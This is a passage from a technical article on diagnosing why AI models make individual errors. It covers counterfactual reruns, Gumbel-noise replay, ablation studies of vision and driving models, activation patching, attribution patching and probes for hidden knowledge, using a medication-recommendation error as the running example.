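Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show how closely statistics can pin this number down. Suppose investigators take many similar records and place the allergy at random either on page one or next to the question. The model makes the error in 60% of the first group and 20% of the second. Perhaps every record that goes wrong with the allergy next to the question would also go wrong with it on page one. Moving the allergy would then prevent 40 of every 60 page-one errors, and PN would be 67%. Or perhaps the two positions cause errors in different records, in which case moving the allergy would prevent all 60, and PN would be 100%. The data fit both possibilities. In a randomised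 comparison like this one, the lower bound is

PN ≥ 1 − 1/RR

where RR is the ratio of the two error rates, here 3. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a ratio above 2, which guarantees that PN is above 50%.

### Running the model twice

An investigator can run a model on both versions of a record and, if nothing else differs between the runs, observe the counterfactual directly. A drug's effect on a patient has to be estimated, because nobody can observe the same patient both taking the drug and not taking it. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) lists what must stay fixed between runs: the model's weights, its full input, the decoding procedure, the state of the random number generator and the numerical environment. For an agent that searches the web or queries databases between steps, the investigator also needs recordings of what those tools returned, because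 a web page can change between runs even if the random seed is fixed.

Rounding can change a model's reply even when the prompt stays the same, which is easy to overlook. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the last digits. Servers process several users' requests in one batch, and the order can depend on the size of the batch. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab changed the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 replies were identical.

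The fix makes models slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%, and according to *LLM-42* (2026), engineers mostly reserve such methods for debugging and verification. The original error therefore usually comes from a server that didn't use them, and a rerun may not reproduce it. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the numerical differences hardly matter for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but can matter a lot between 0.2 and 0.8, a range that includes close calls between two drugs.

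If exact reruns are impossible, unedited reruns show how much the output varies by chance. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) used this control for language-model agents playing a social deduction game. The researchers saved 30 games at the start of each day of play, then replayed each day with one player's speech rewritten and again with nothing rewritten. They measured the effect of the rewriting against the unedited replays.

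Even with exact reruns, the investigator must choose which counterfactual matters. Deleting the allergy from page one may leave the answer unchanged, while moving it elsewhere in the record corrects the answer. These results are compatible because the answer didn't depend on whether page one listed the allergy, but the error did depend on where the record listed it. The first result is useful to a developer who wants to know whether the model uses page one, and the second to a hospital deciding how to lay out its records.

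### Was it an unlucky draw?

In the earlier sampling example, the software drew amoxicillin 27% of the time even though nitrofurantoin had the higher score. If an investigator edits that prompt and reruns it with fresh randomness, the answer will be nitrofurantoin 73% of the time even if the edit was irrelevant, so a single rerun can make it seem that the edit corrected the error.

The Gumbel-max method separates the model's scores from the luck of the draw. At a temperature of 1, the software picks the token i with the largest value of

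z(i) + g(i), where g(i) = −ln(−ln u(i))

Here z(i) is the token's logit and u(i) is a random number between 0 and 1. Each token has the same probability as in ordinary sampling, but the software can store the noise g(i) and reuse it after an edit. Suppose u was 0.44 for nitrofurantoin and 0.80 for amoxicillin, so the noise is 0.2 for nitrofurantoin and 1.5 for amoxicillin. The table adds this noise to illustrative scores.

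| Record | Nitrofurantoin | Amoxicillin | Answer with stored noise | Chance of amoxicillin with fresh noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 + 0.2 = 3.2 | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 | Amoxicillin | 27% |
| Allergy deleted | 3 + 0.2 = 3.2 | 5 + 1.5 = 6.5 | Amoxicillin | 88% |
| Allergy moved next to question | 3 + 0.2 = 3.2 | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 | Nitrofurantoin | 12% |

Moving the mention of the allergy would have prevented this error even with the same random draw. Deleting it raises the chance of amoxicillin from 27% to 88%, so the model did use the allergy, and the error came from an unlucky draw. But the deletion leaves the answer unchanged, as it would if the model had ignored the allergy, so an investigator who compared only the answers would wrongly diagnose a perception or reliance failure.

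Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) built this method into two language models in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*. The method has a useful property called counterfactual stability. Suppose the sampler picks token A when A has a probability of 0.6 and B has 0.4. If an edit raises A to 0.7 and lowers B to 0.3, the sampler will pick A again when given the same noise. Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator at every token, because reusing the original seed isn't enough when the rerun starts from a different point in the text.

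Long answers can diverge even when the noise is replayed. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a story about a Captain Lyra, changed the name to Maeve and replayed the noise. The new story began with the same plot, but Maeve was reunited with a lost love at the end, whereas Lyra had lost everything. For the doctor's assistant, an investigator should compare the recommended drugs rather than the wording around them. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) extends the method to agents, which also requires a model of how the environment responds to each action.

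If nobody stored the noise, an investigator can draw noise that would have produced the observed token. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) draw a total for the winning token, then draw lower totals for all the others, and subtract the logits to get the noise. Repeating this many times gives a probability instead of a definite answer. In the example, amoxicillin won the original draw, so its noise exceeded nitrofurantoin's by more than 1. To win again after the move, its noise would have had to be more than 2 higher. The probabilities are 27% and 12%, so amoxicillin would have won again in about 44% of cases (12/27). The probability that the error depended on the allergy's position is therefore about 56%, which equals 1 − 1/RR for these two rates.

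The 56% figure assumes a sampler that uses Gumbel noise. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that two samplers can give every token the same probability and still produce different counterfactuals. LMSYS's deterministic software uses Gumbel noise generated from a seed, so an investigator can replay what it did. If the software samples in another way, the 56% figure describes a process it didn't use.

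Stored noise can also mislead if an edit changes what a token means. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent in a text game that meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. In the edited game it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face the lion. Reusing the noise inferred from the first choice makes the agent more likely to pick option 2 again, even though its first choice was cautious. Pona and colleagues instead carry over the meaning of the choice, in this case caution. An investigator who edits a multiple-choice question can avoid this problem by keeping the options in the same order.

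### Unchanged answers to changed pictures

Removing a piece of evidence is hard because the rest of the input often hints at it. Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, showed vision-language models pictures that contained a particular object, such as a baseball glove, and asked whether it was there. They then blacked out the object itself, blacked out the whole rectangle around it, or used an image generator to replace it with something unrelated. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for the six models tested on all three edits.

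| Model | Original | Object blacked out | Rectangle blacked out | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |

The first edit leaves a black shape in the outline of the object. A glove-shaped patch on a baseball player's hand is good evidence of a glove, so "yes" is a reasonable answer. The rectangle hides the outline, and every model said "yes" less often. Replacement is the best test of the three because it makes "no" the right answer. The models still said "yes" to between 27% and 63% of these pictures. Some of these answers may have been caused by faulty edits, but many probably came from the surrounding scene. Lan and colleagues also found that the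 models' preference for "yes" over "no" often weakened even when their answer stayed the same.

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, measured this kind of shift separately for each question, which makes the method relevant to single errors. Software located the part of the picture that the question was about and blurred it. Zhang then calculated

VSI = Σ p(i) ln(p(i)/q(i))

where p(i) and q(i) are the probabilities of token i coming next before and after the blur, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. A score below 0.05 counted as insensitive. On a yes/no question, a drop in the probability of "yes" from 90% to 78% scores almost exactly 0.05, so an "insensitive" answer can still shift noticeably.

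Across six models and three sets of questions, 40% to 97% of the questions scored below 0.05. The models did use the pictures. When Zhang blurred the whole image in a sample of 200 questions, the share of insensitive questions for Qwen3-VL-8B was 6%, compared with 41.5% when only the relevant region was blurred. The rest of the picture may often have been enough to answer the question.

Insensitivity also doesn't mean the answer is wrong. On questions about whether an object was present, Qwen3-VL-8B got 10.5% of the least sensitive fifth wrong and none of the most sensitive fifth. On a set about basic visual features, the pattern reversed, with error rates of 15% for the least sensitive fifth and 25% for the most sensitive.

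Zhang attributes insensitivity to a failure to use information that the image encoder had registered. The evidence comes from 83 questions on which Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive. Probes on the six models' image encoders distinguished blurred pictures from clear ones with 72% to 79% accuracy, but the blur changed the models' top token on only 2% to 11% of the questions. Zhang subtracts the second figure from the first and reports a gap of 0.66 to 0.71.

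This experiment doesn't establish a reliance failure. The probes detected the blur, not the answer, and the answer shouldn't change if a blurred dog is still recognisable as a dog. The size of the gap is also misleading. A probe that guessed at random would be right half the time, so even an encoder that carried no information about the blur would show a gap of about 0.4 to 0.5. A probe for the answer, tested on the errors, would be much more informative.

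### A car that brakes too late

*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence because it compared pairs of simulated scenes that differed only in whether a stationary obstacle blocked the lane. It tested Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model that takes camera images and the car's recent motion, writes out its reasoning and plans the next 6.4 seconds of driving. The planned path ran into the obstacle in 58.1% of samples at six sites and 65.0% at six others.

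A linear probe on the model's visual representation distinguished scenes with the obstacle from those without it (AUROC 0.998). Since the paired scenes were otherwise identical, the probe had little else to detect. The plans also responded to the obstacle. When it was 8 metres away, most braked almost to a stop, but too late to avoid it. The model depended too weakly on the obstacle, and a test that only checked whether the plan changed would have missed the failure.

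Cercola and colleagues removed one input at a time from 120 real driving clips to find out what the plans depended on instead. Removing the car's recent motion shifted the plan along the road roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. In 273 other real scenes, the planned distance was correlated with the car's speed (0.645) but not with the distance to an object ahead (0.009). The lack of correlation with the object's distance is weak evidence of a fault, because most of the objects were cars parked at the kerb, for which the driver had no need to brake.

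The model might also have been unable to produce a safe plan. To test this, the researchers gave the planning step the obstacle's exact position and penalised plans that went too far. Collisions with the obstacle fell from 58.1% to 14.5% of samples at the first six sites and from 65.0% to 6.0% at the other six. At the first six, all the remaining collisions were at 8 metres, where some obstacles left no room to stop. When the researchers instead estimated the position from the model's own visual representation, the rate at the other six sites fell to 11.7%. The model therefore represented roughly where the obstacle was and could produce a safe plan. But its own planning made too little use of that information, which is good evidence of a reliance failure.

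### Edits that change more than one thing

An edited input can look unnatural, and the model may respond to that instead of to the intended change. Cercola and colleagues inserted a stationary car into reconstructions of real roads, and the share of runs with a front collision rose by 54 percentage points across 24 pairs. But the model might have ignored the car because it looked out of place, so they ran a second test with a car that was already in the recording and either kept driving or stopped. In the 24 scenes where avoiding the stopped car required braking, the model hit it 13 times, and it never hit the car when the car kept driving. The failure was evidently not just a reaction to an artificial-looking car.

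In another edit, they turned a stopped car from facing along the lane to standing across it. The share of the model's written reasoning that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, while the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. The reasoning seems to have had little effect on the plan, but the edit changed the picture as well as the reasoning, so the researchers treat the result only as supporting evidence.

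Edits to the patient's record have similar side effects. Deleting the allergy may leave an empty "Allergies" heading that a real record would not contain. A nurse's note elsewhere may still mention a rash after amoxicillin, so a model that still avoided the drug could be using the note. Writing "no known allergies" avoids the empty heading but adds a new claim. Moving the allergy line next to the question also makes it more prominent.

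The investigator can use several edits with different side effects and check whether the results agree. Making the same kind of edit to an irrelevant detail, such as the name of the patient's pharmacy, also helps. If moving the pharmacy's name next to the question also changes the recommendation to nitrofurantoin, the investigator can't attribute the correction to the allergy's new position.

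## Where inside the model was the information lost?

Suppose a probe detects the allergy in the amoxicillin run, but deleting the allergy from the record doesn't change the recommendation. In that case, the information reached the model's hidden states but didn't affect the answer. An investigator has to change the hidden states themselves to find out where the information was lost.

The theory comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides an effect among the routes it takes. For example, a drug might prevent strokes partly by lowering blood pressure, which would make blood pressure a mediator. In a language model, the cause is a difference between two inputs, the outcome is a score computed from the output, and the mediator can be any internal component. It is often a hidden state or an attention head. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head moves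 information between tokens in its own way.

### Copying a state from one run into another

Activation patching needs two prompts and three runs. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, gives a simple example:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and save its hidden states.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome".
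3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace the hidden state at one layer and token position with the saved one. The later layers then compute as usual.

If the output shifts toward "Paris", the copied state carried enough information to change the answer. Researchers usually repeat the third run at many layers and positions.

For the amoxicillin error, the investigator needs a good run to compare with the failed one. The investigator can create one by swapping the positions of the allergy line on page one and an equally long line about the patient's pharmacy next to the question. The two records then have the same number of tokens, so their positions match. If the model recommends nitrofurantoin for the swapped record, the investigator can patch in either direction. Restoring (also called denoising) copies a state from the good run into the failed run, and spoiling (noising) does the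 reverse. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for this kind of work, treats restoring as a test of whether a component is sufficient for the good result and spoiling as a test of whether it is necessary.

The last token position, where the model picks its next token, is a natural place to start. Suppose restoring the good run's state there has no effect before layer 18 but corrects the answer from layer 18 onward. By layer 18 of the good run, attention has brought the information needed for the answer to the last position, where later layers can use it. In the failed run, that information evidently didn't arrive in a usable form. If a probe also finds the allergy in the failed run's hidden states for page one, the most likely explanation is a reliance failure in which attention didn't carry it to the last position.

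### One component, two verdicts

Restoring and spoiling can give opposite results for the same component. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, explain why. Let Y be nitrofurantoin's lead over amoxicillin in logits, a the input of the good run, a′ the input of the failed run, and M the component under test. Four scores matter:

- Y(a) is the score in the good run.
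- Y(a′) is the score in the failed run.
- Y(a, M(a′)) is the score in the good run with M spoiled.
- Y(a′, M(a)) is the score in the failed run with M restored.

The effects are then

total effect: TE = Y(a) − Y(a′)

indirect effect, from spoiling: NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

pure indirect effect, from restoring: PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

interaction effect: INT = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′)

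It follows that NIE = PIE + INT. The interaction effect is the part of the component's measured effect that depends on the state of the rest of the model. (NIE stands for "natural indirect effect". Judea Pearl originally gave that name to the quantity that Vaidvanathan and colleagues call PIE, so a report should state which run the investigator patched.)

Two invented cases show how much the verdicts can differ. In the first, two attention heads each copy the allergy to the last position, and either copy is enough. In the second, one head carries the fact that the patient has an allergy, another carries the name of the drug, and the model needs both. The table gives the results of testing one head in each case, with scores measured relative to the failed run.

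| | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Good run, Y(a) | 4 | 4 |
| Good run, head spoiled, Y(a, M(a′)) | 4 | 0 |
| Failed run, head restored, Y(a′, M(a)) | 4 | 0 |
| Failed run, Y(a′) | 0 | 0 |
| Indirect effect (spoiling) | 0 | 4 |
| Pure indirect effect (restoring) | 4 | 0 |
| Interaction effect | −4 | 4 |

When two heads are redundant, an investigator who only spoils one of them would conclude that it plays no part, and an investigator who only restores it would attribute the whole error to it. When the model needs both heads, the first investigator would attribute the whole error to that head, and the second would conclude that it plays no part.

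Restoring is closer to the "but for" question about an actual error, because it starts from the failed run and tests whether a working component would have prevented the failure. But if two heads failed and the model needs both, restoring either one alone changes nothing, so the test identifies neither. The investigator would have to restore them together. That quickly becomes impractical without a good guess about which components belong together, since a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 523,776 pairs of heads.

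Interactions can also be small. In the earlier example, where the model registered and used the allergy at 80% strength, nitrofurantoin was 0.08 points behind. With both at full strength, it would lead by 1 point. Raising use to full strength in the failed run improves nitrofurantoin's margin by 0.48 points, and lowering use to 80% in the good run reduces it by 0.60. The interaction effect is the difference, 0.12 points, and both tests identify use as a cause.

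### How often do the verdicts disagree?

Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of several models by each measure and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for a grammar task whose two prompts differed by one word, singular in one and plural in the other. In another task, the model has to name who received something, as in "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to". The correlation there was 0.919 when the contrasting prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it replaced all the names with unrelated ones. It was lower still in some larger models, at 0.15 for GPT-2 medium on this task with all the names replaced and 0.10 for GPT-2 XL on a task about completing a range of years.

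The pattern follows from a bound that they prove:

|INT| ≤ ‖δ(M)‖ × ‖δ(B)‖ × C

Here δ(M) is the difference between the component's states in the two runs, δ(B) is the difference in everything that bypasses the component, and C measures how sharply the later layers' response curves. Similar prompts make both differences small. The interaction disappears if the later layers' response is linear. This was the case for every component in 99 of 129 small programs that other researchers had compiled into transformers to test interpretability methods. A method can therefore do well on such a benchmark and still give misleading results on a real model.

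Two heads in GPT-2 small resemble the invented cases. Restoring head 9 in layer 9, which copies the right name to the output, raised that name's lead by 2.58 points on average, the most of any of the 144 heads. Spoiling the same head lowered the lead by only 0.29 points, the 12th-largest drop. Restoring head 5 in layer 5, which helps the model deal with the repeated name, raised the lead by 0.02 points, while spoiling it lowered the lead by 1.08.

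However, a contrasting prompt that is too similar to the original can hide components. Head 5 in layer 5 ranks second by spoiling when the contrasting prompt contains only unrelated names. When the prompt just swaps the names, one name still occurs twice, so the heads that respond to repetition behave almost the same on both prompts. Ranking by spoiling then leaves head 5 and three others of its type out of the top 26.

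These figures are also averages over 1,000 prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads that earlier researchers had linked to the task, the effect of restoring the head had a standard deviation larger than its mean. Head 0 in layer 10 had a mean effect of 0.82, and the reported confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.05. If the effects follow a normal distribution, restoring this head would favour the wrong name on about a fifth of the prompts. A head's average effect is therefore weak evidence about its part in a particular error.

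### When other components take over

Spoiling a component can also have little effect because later parts of the model make up for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied this behaviour in individual heads. They compared the change in the right token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, which is the amount the head itself adds to that logit:

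self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit. The researchers replace the head's output with its output on an unrelated text, and the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Some of this repair is a side effect of arithmetic. Before computing logits, the model divides the hidden state by a measure of its size. Removing a head's output usually makes the state smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this restores about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. In other cases, a later neuron had been cancelling part of what the head added, and removing the head also removes the cancellation. If the neuron had been cancelling 70%, the logit falls by only 30% of the head's direct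 effect.

Some heads are also true backups. In GPT-2 small, spoiling head 2 in layer 10 took 0.05 points from the right name when the rest of the model was intact, but 0.31 points after Vaidvanathan and colleagues disabled the three heads that normally copy the name. Disabling more of the model can also do less damage. Spoiling the 26 heads linked to the task cut the right name's lead by 4.75 points, while spoiling all 144 heads cut it by 3.68. The other 118 heads help while the 26 are working, but favour the wrong name when the 26 are spoiled.

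Self-repair varies greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model does better without the head. An investigator therefore can't correct a single result with an average rate of repair. If spoiling a head in the good run changes nothing, the head may still have carried the information about the allergy. Restoring a head has a similar weakness, because a later neuron may cancel much of what the head adds.

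### Tracing an effect that is missing

Patching works best when two inputs produce different outputs and the investigator wants to know which components carry the difference. A reliance failure is harder to trace because the difference is missing. The obvious comparison is between the original record and the same record without the allergy, but the model recommends amoxicillin for both. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, notes that it is often useful to divide a patch's effect by the gap between the two runs:

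share restored = (Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)) / (Y(a) − Y(a′))

In a complete reliance failure, the gap is zero, so the share is undefined. If the gap is 0.05 logits and a patch moves the score by 0.04, the share is 80% even though the gap is tiny.

The investigator therefore needs a run in which the model did use the allergy, and the choice of run affects what patching can show. In the run with the swapped record, the allergy is next to the question. Patching from that run can show whether the later layers use the allergy information once it reaches them. But the model may use different attention heads to retrieve information from a few tokens away than from several pages away, so the patch may not identify the head that should have retrieved the allergy from page one.

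Another patient's record, with the allergy on page one and a correct recommendation, would keep the distance the same. But it would differ in diagnoses, age and laboratory results, and the copied state would carry those differences too. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a state from one context may be incompatible with another context.

Another problem with any good run is that, in the late layers, the last position may already encode the answer. Copying that state would then transfer "nitrofurantoin" rather than "allergic to penicillin", and would correct the error regardless of its cause. A useful control is to patch from a run on a patient who has no allergy but whose bacteria resist amoxicillin, so that the model recommends nitrofurantoin for a different reason. If that patch also corrects the error, the investigator has moved the answer and learned little about the allergy.

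### The visual ignorance study

Zhou and colleagues' study of edited pictures is one of the most direct attempts to locate a reliance failure. They used 197 pairs of pictures in which an edit, such as the ostrich's third leg, changed the correct count. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the correct count for only 6 of the edited pictures.

In about half of the smaller model's answers that followed the familiar count, a probe detected the true count at some intermediate layer. For the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share was 62.5%. In later layers, the familiar count replaced the true one. This is good evidence that the models often represented the edit, but some detections may be due to chance, because a match at a single layer was enough to count.

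To find where the edit affected the answer, the researchers patched the 3B model, which has 36 layers numbered 0 to 35. They ran it on the original picture but replaced the hidden state at the last position with the one from the edited picture. The table shows the average shift in logits toward the edited picture's true count.

| State replaced at the last position | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Layers 4 to 10 | Negligible |
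| Input to layer 27 | 0.067 |
| Layer 27, after attention | 0.227 |
| Output of layer 27 | 0.223 |
| Layers 25 to 31 together | 0.247 |
| Output of the last layer | 0.301 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the edit has little influence on the answer until the late layers, where its influence rises sharply at the attention step of layer 27. They also found that changes in the probe's reading predicted changes in the output weakly in the middle layers and strongly in the late ones. That pattern recurred in two other models.

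Part of this result follows from the design. The model computes its output only from the last layer's state at the last position, so replacing that state must reproduce the output for the edited picture, and 0.301 is just the average difference between the two runs. This is also why a probe's reading tracks the output so closely near the last layer. The last token of the question is the same in both runs, so replacing its embedding would change nothing. The shift therefore had to start at zero and end at 0.301 whatever the model did in between, and the experiment's real finding is where the rise occurs.

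The shifts in early layers may be small because the patch changed only the last position. The image tokens still held states from the original picture, so later layers could read the original count from those tokens and overwrite the patch. Alternatively, later layers may never have used the count at the last position. This experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues showed models pictures of oddly coloured objects. At one layer, chosen separately for each model, they replaced the model's internal states with those from a run on a normal picture. Replacing only the states at the last position switched the answer to the usual colour in 0% to 1% of cases. Replacing the states at every position switched it in 60% to 84%, but this is expected by design, because all the later layers then work entirely from the normal picture. Replacing only the image tokens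 switched 51% to 84% of the answers, while replacing only the text tokens switched at most 2%. At those layers, the colour still affected the answer mainly through the image tokens, so replacing only the last position would miss it.

Layer 27 of Qwen2.5-VL-3B may therefore be where attention normally brings the count from the image to the last position, but that doesn't identify where the information was lost. The model almost always failed on the edited picture, so those runs couldn't supply a state in which it had used the extra leg. The patches traced only the 0.301 logits of influence that the edit had, not the influence it should have had.

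Zhou and colleagues had a better contrast, a version of the 3B model trained further on such pairs. This training raised accuracy on the pictures they analysed from 11.6% to 65.2%. They replaced groups of layers in the original model with the retrained ones and got the largest improvement from replacing the last 14 to 20 layers. Replacing only middle layers gave 24.3% accuracy. This suggests that changes in the later half of the model can repair much of the failure. But the failure may have arisen elsewhere, and the retrained model may partly have learned the edited pictures themselves.

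### The blur test

In the same study, Zhou and colleagues also tested three models on 12 sets of questions about pictures, blurring each picture in seven steps until even the outlines of objects had disappeared. Averaged over the 12 sets, 28.7% to 48.1% of answers stayed the same at every step, depending on the model. On RePOPE, which asks whether an object is in the picture, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, but accuracy among the unchanged answers was 93.3%. Zhou and colleagues argue that models get credit on benchmarks for answers that don't depend on the visual detail.

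An answer that stays the same under blur can't go from right to wrong, so the 93.3% accuracy of the unchanged answers shows only that they were right about as often as the rest when the pictures were sharp. A model that used the pictures properly could also produce this pattern. For example, a model might answer perfectly when it can make out the picture and say "no" when it can't. If half the right answers are "no", half its answers would stay the same under blur, all of those would be right, and its overall accuracy would fall to 50%. The figures for RePOPE are close to this, with about half the answers unchanged.

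Zhou and colleagues note that an unchanged answer can be justified if the blurred picture still contains enough evidence. A single unchanged answer in this test is therefore weak evidence of a reliance failure. The evidence would be stronger if the model had also answered wrongly on the sharp picture and a probe had detected the right answer there.

### A faster estimate from gradients

Patching every component separately can be expensive. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a prompt of 1,024 tokens involves 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and each would need its own run. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. Let h be a component's state in the run that the investigator wants to patch, δ the difference between that state and its replacement, and S(h) the output score as a function of h. The exact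 effect of the patch is

Δ = S(h + δ) − S(h)

and the estimate is

Δ̂ = ∇S(h) · δ

where ∇S(h) is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score changes with each number in h. Two ordinary runs supply the states, and one backward pass through the model supplies the gradients for every component.

The estimate assumes that the rest of the model responds linearly, and Kramár and colleagues found two ways in which this makes it miss important components. First, an attention weight can be saturated, or close to its maximum. A small change in its inputs then barely affects it, so the gradient is almost zero, but a large change could switch it off. They address this by recalculating the attention weights exactly. Second, a component's effects can cancel if they are positive by one route and negative by another, and a small error in either can make the estimated total far too small. To address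 this, they repeat the gradient calculation with a different layer cut out each time.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to curvature in the rest of the network:

Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Here H is a matrix of second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes. Earlier corrections used only the curvature at the component. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times larger than this local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it. Adding the term ½ δᵀHδ to the estimate requires about one more backward pass per component. When δ is large, they divide the patch into several smaller steps and recalculate the gradient and curvature at each.

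A single second-order correction may not be enough. Suppose the score is 4/(1 + exp(−x)), which is nearly flat at x = 6, and the patch lowers x to −2. The exact effect is −3.51, but the gradient estimate is −0.08, and adding the second-order term only brings it to −0.39. Splitting the change into four equal steps and applying the same correction at each gives −3.80.

Zhang and Wang's results vary just as widely. The table gives the average error, as a percentage of the range of true effects, for the five heads with the largest true effects.

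| Model and task | Gradient estimate | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, recipient's name | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, recipient's name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, recipient's name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

A single correction overshot badly in Pythia-410M, and even five steps barely helped in Gemma 2 9B on factual questions. Errors of this size can change which components an investigator examines. In GPT-2, for example, head 11 in layer 4 ranked 7th by its exact effect but 27th by the gradient estimate, and one correction moved it up to 12th.

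Zhang and Wang also propose a warning score, |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|), which compares the second-order term with the estimate. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components, including 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large, so the score is better for deciding what to recheck than what to discard.

For a single prompt, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) suggests patching a small sample of components exactly and adding the sample's median error to all the unmeasured estimates. This works when most errors on a prompt have the same sign. On Gemma 2 9B, it cut the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to exactly patch the components with the largest estimates. Both methods already found the ten most important components almost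 perfectly, so the improvement matters mainly for smaller effects.

All these methods estimate the effect of patching one component, so even a perfect estimate would include interaction effects and self-repair. For one error, exact patching is often practical if the investigator starts with large components. Testing the last position at each of 32 layers takes 32 patched runs, and testing each of 1,024 heads across the whole record takes 1,024. The investigator can run both sets of tests in each direction and use gradients only to search among individual neurons.

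## Did the model have the right answer and fail to give it?

A model can register the allergy, use it to reach nitrofurantoin and still recommend amoxicillin. Suppose the doctor's software lists four drugs with letters and requires a one-letter answer. If the model selects nitrofurantoin internally but outputs the letter for amoxicillin, the error is a slip. To diagnose a slip, the investigator needs evidence that the model had reached the right answer; finding the allergy in the hidden states isn't enough.

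In the simplest slip, the right token has the top score but random sampling picks another, which the investigator can see from the stored scores. In other slips the wrong token has the top score, and the investigator has to look for the right answer earlier in the computation.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge as the ability to rank answers. Take a question, several right answers (such as different wordings of a name), several plausible wrong ones, and a method that gives each answer a score. The model's knowledge, relative to that scoring method, is

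K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

K is 1 when a score ranks every right answer above every wrong one. An external score uses only the probabilities that the model gives to output tokens, while an internal score can use the model's hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher average K than any external score.

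Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, which the models had to answer from memory. Each model answered every question 1,000 times, and another model graded the answers. The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's hidden state after it processed the question and a candidate answer. The external scores included the model's probability of producing that answer and its probability of judging the answer correct when asked.

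The probe gave the highest average K for every model and type of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than the best external score's (for example, 0.70 instead of 0.50). The difference was 57% for Gemma 2 9B but only 14% for Llama 3 8B.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The table gives Gemma's scores.

| Answer | Probability of producing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
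|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe's ranking is perfect, but "Volvo" scores only 0.080 against 0.065 for "BMW Group", and no answer reaches 0.5. K doesn't measure the size of these margins, so a K of 1 doesn't mean that the hidden states strongly favoured the right answer.

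### Right answers that never appear

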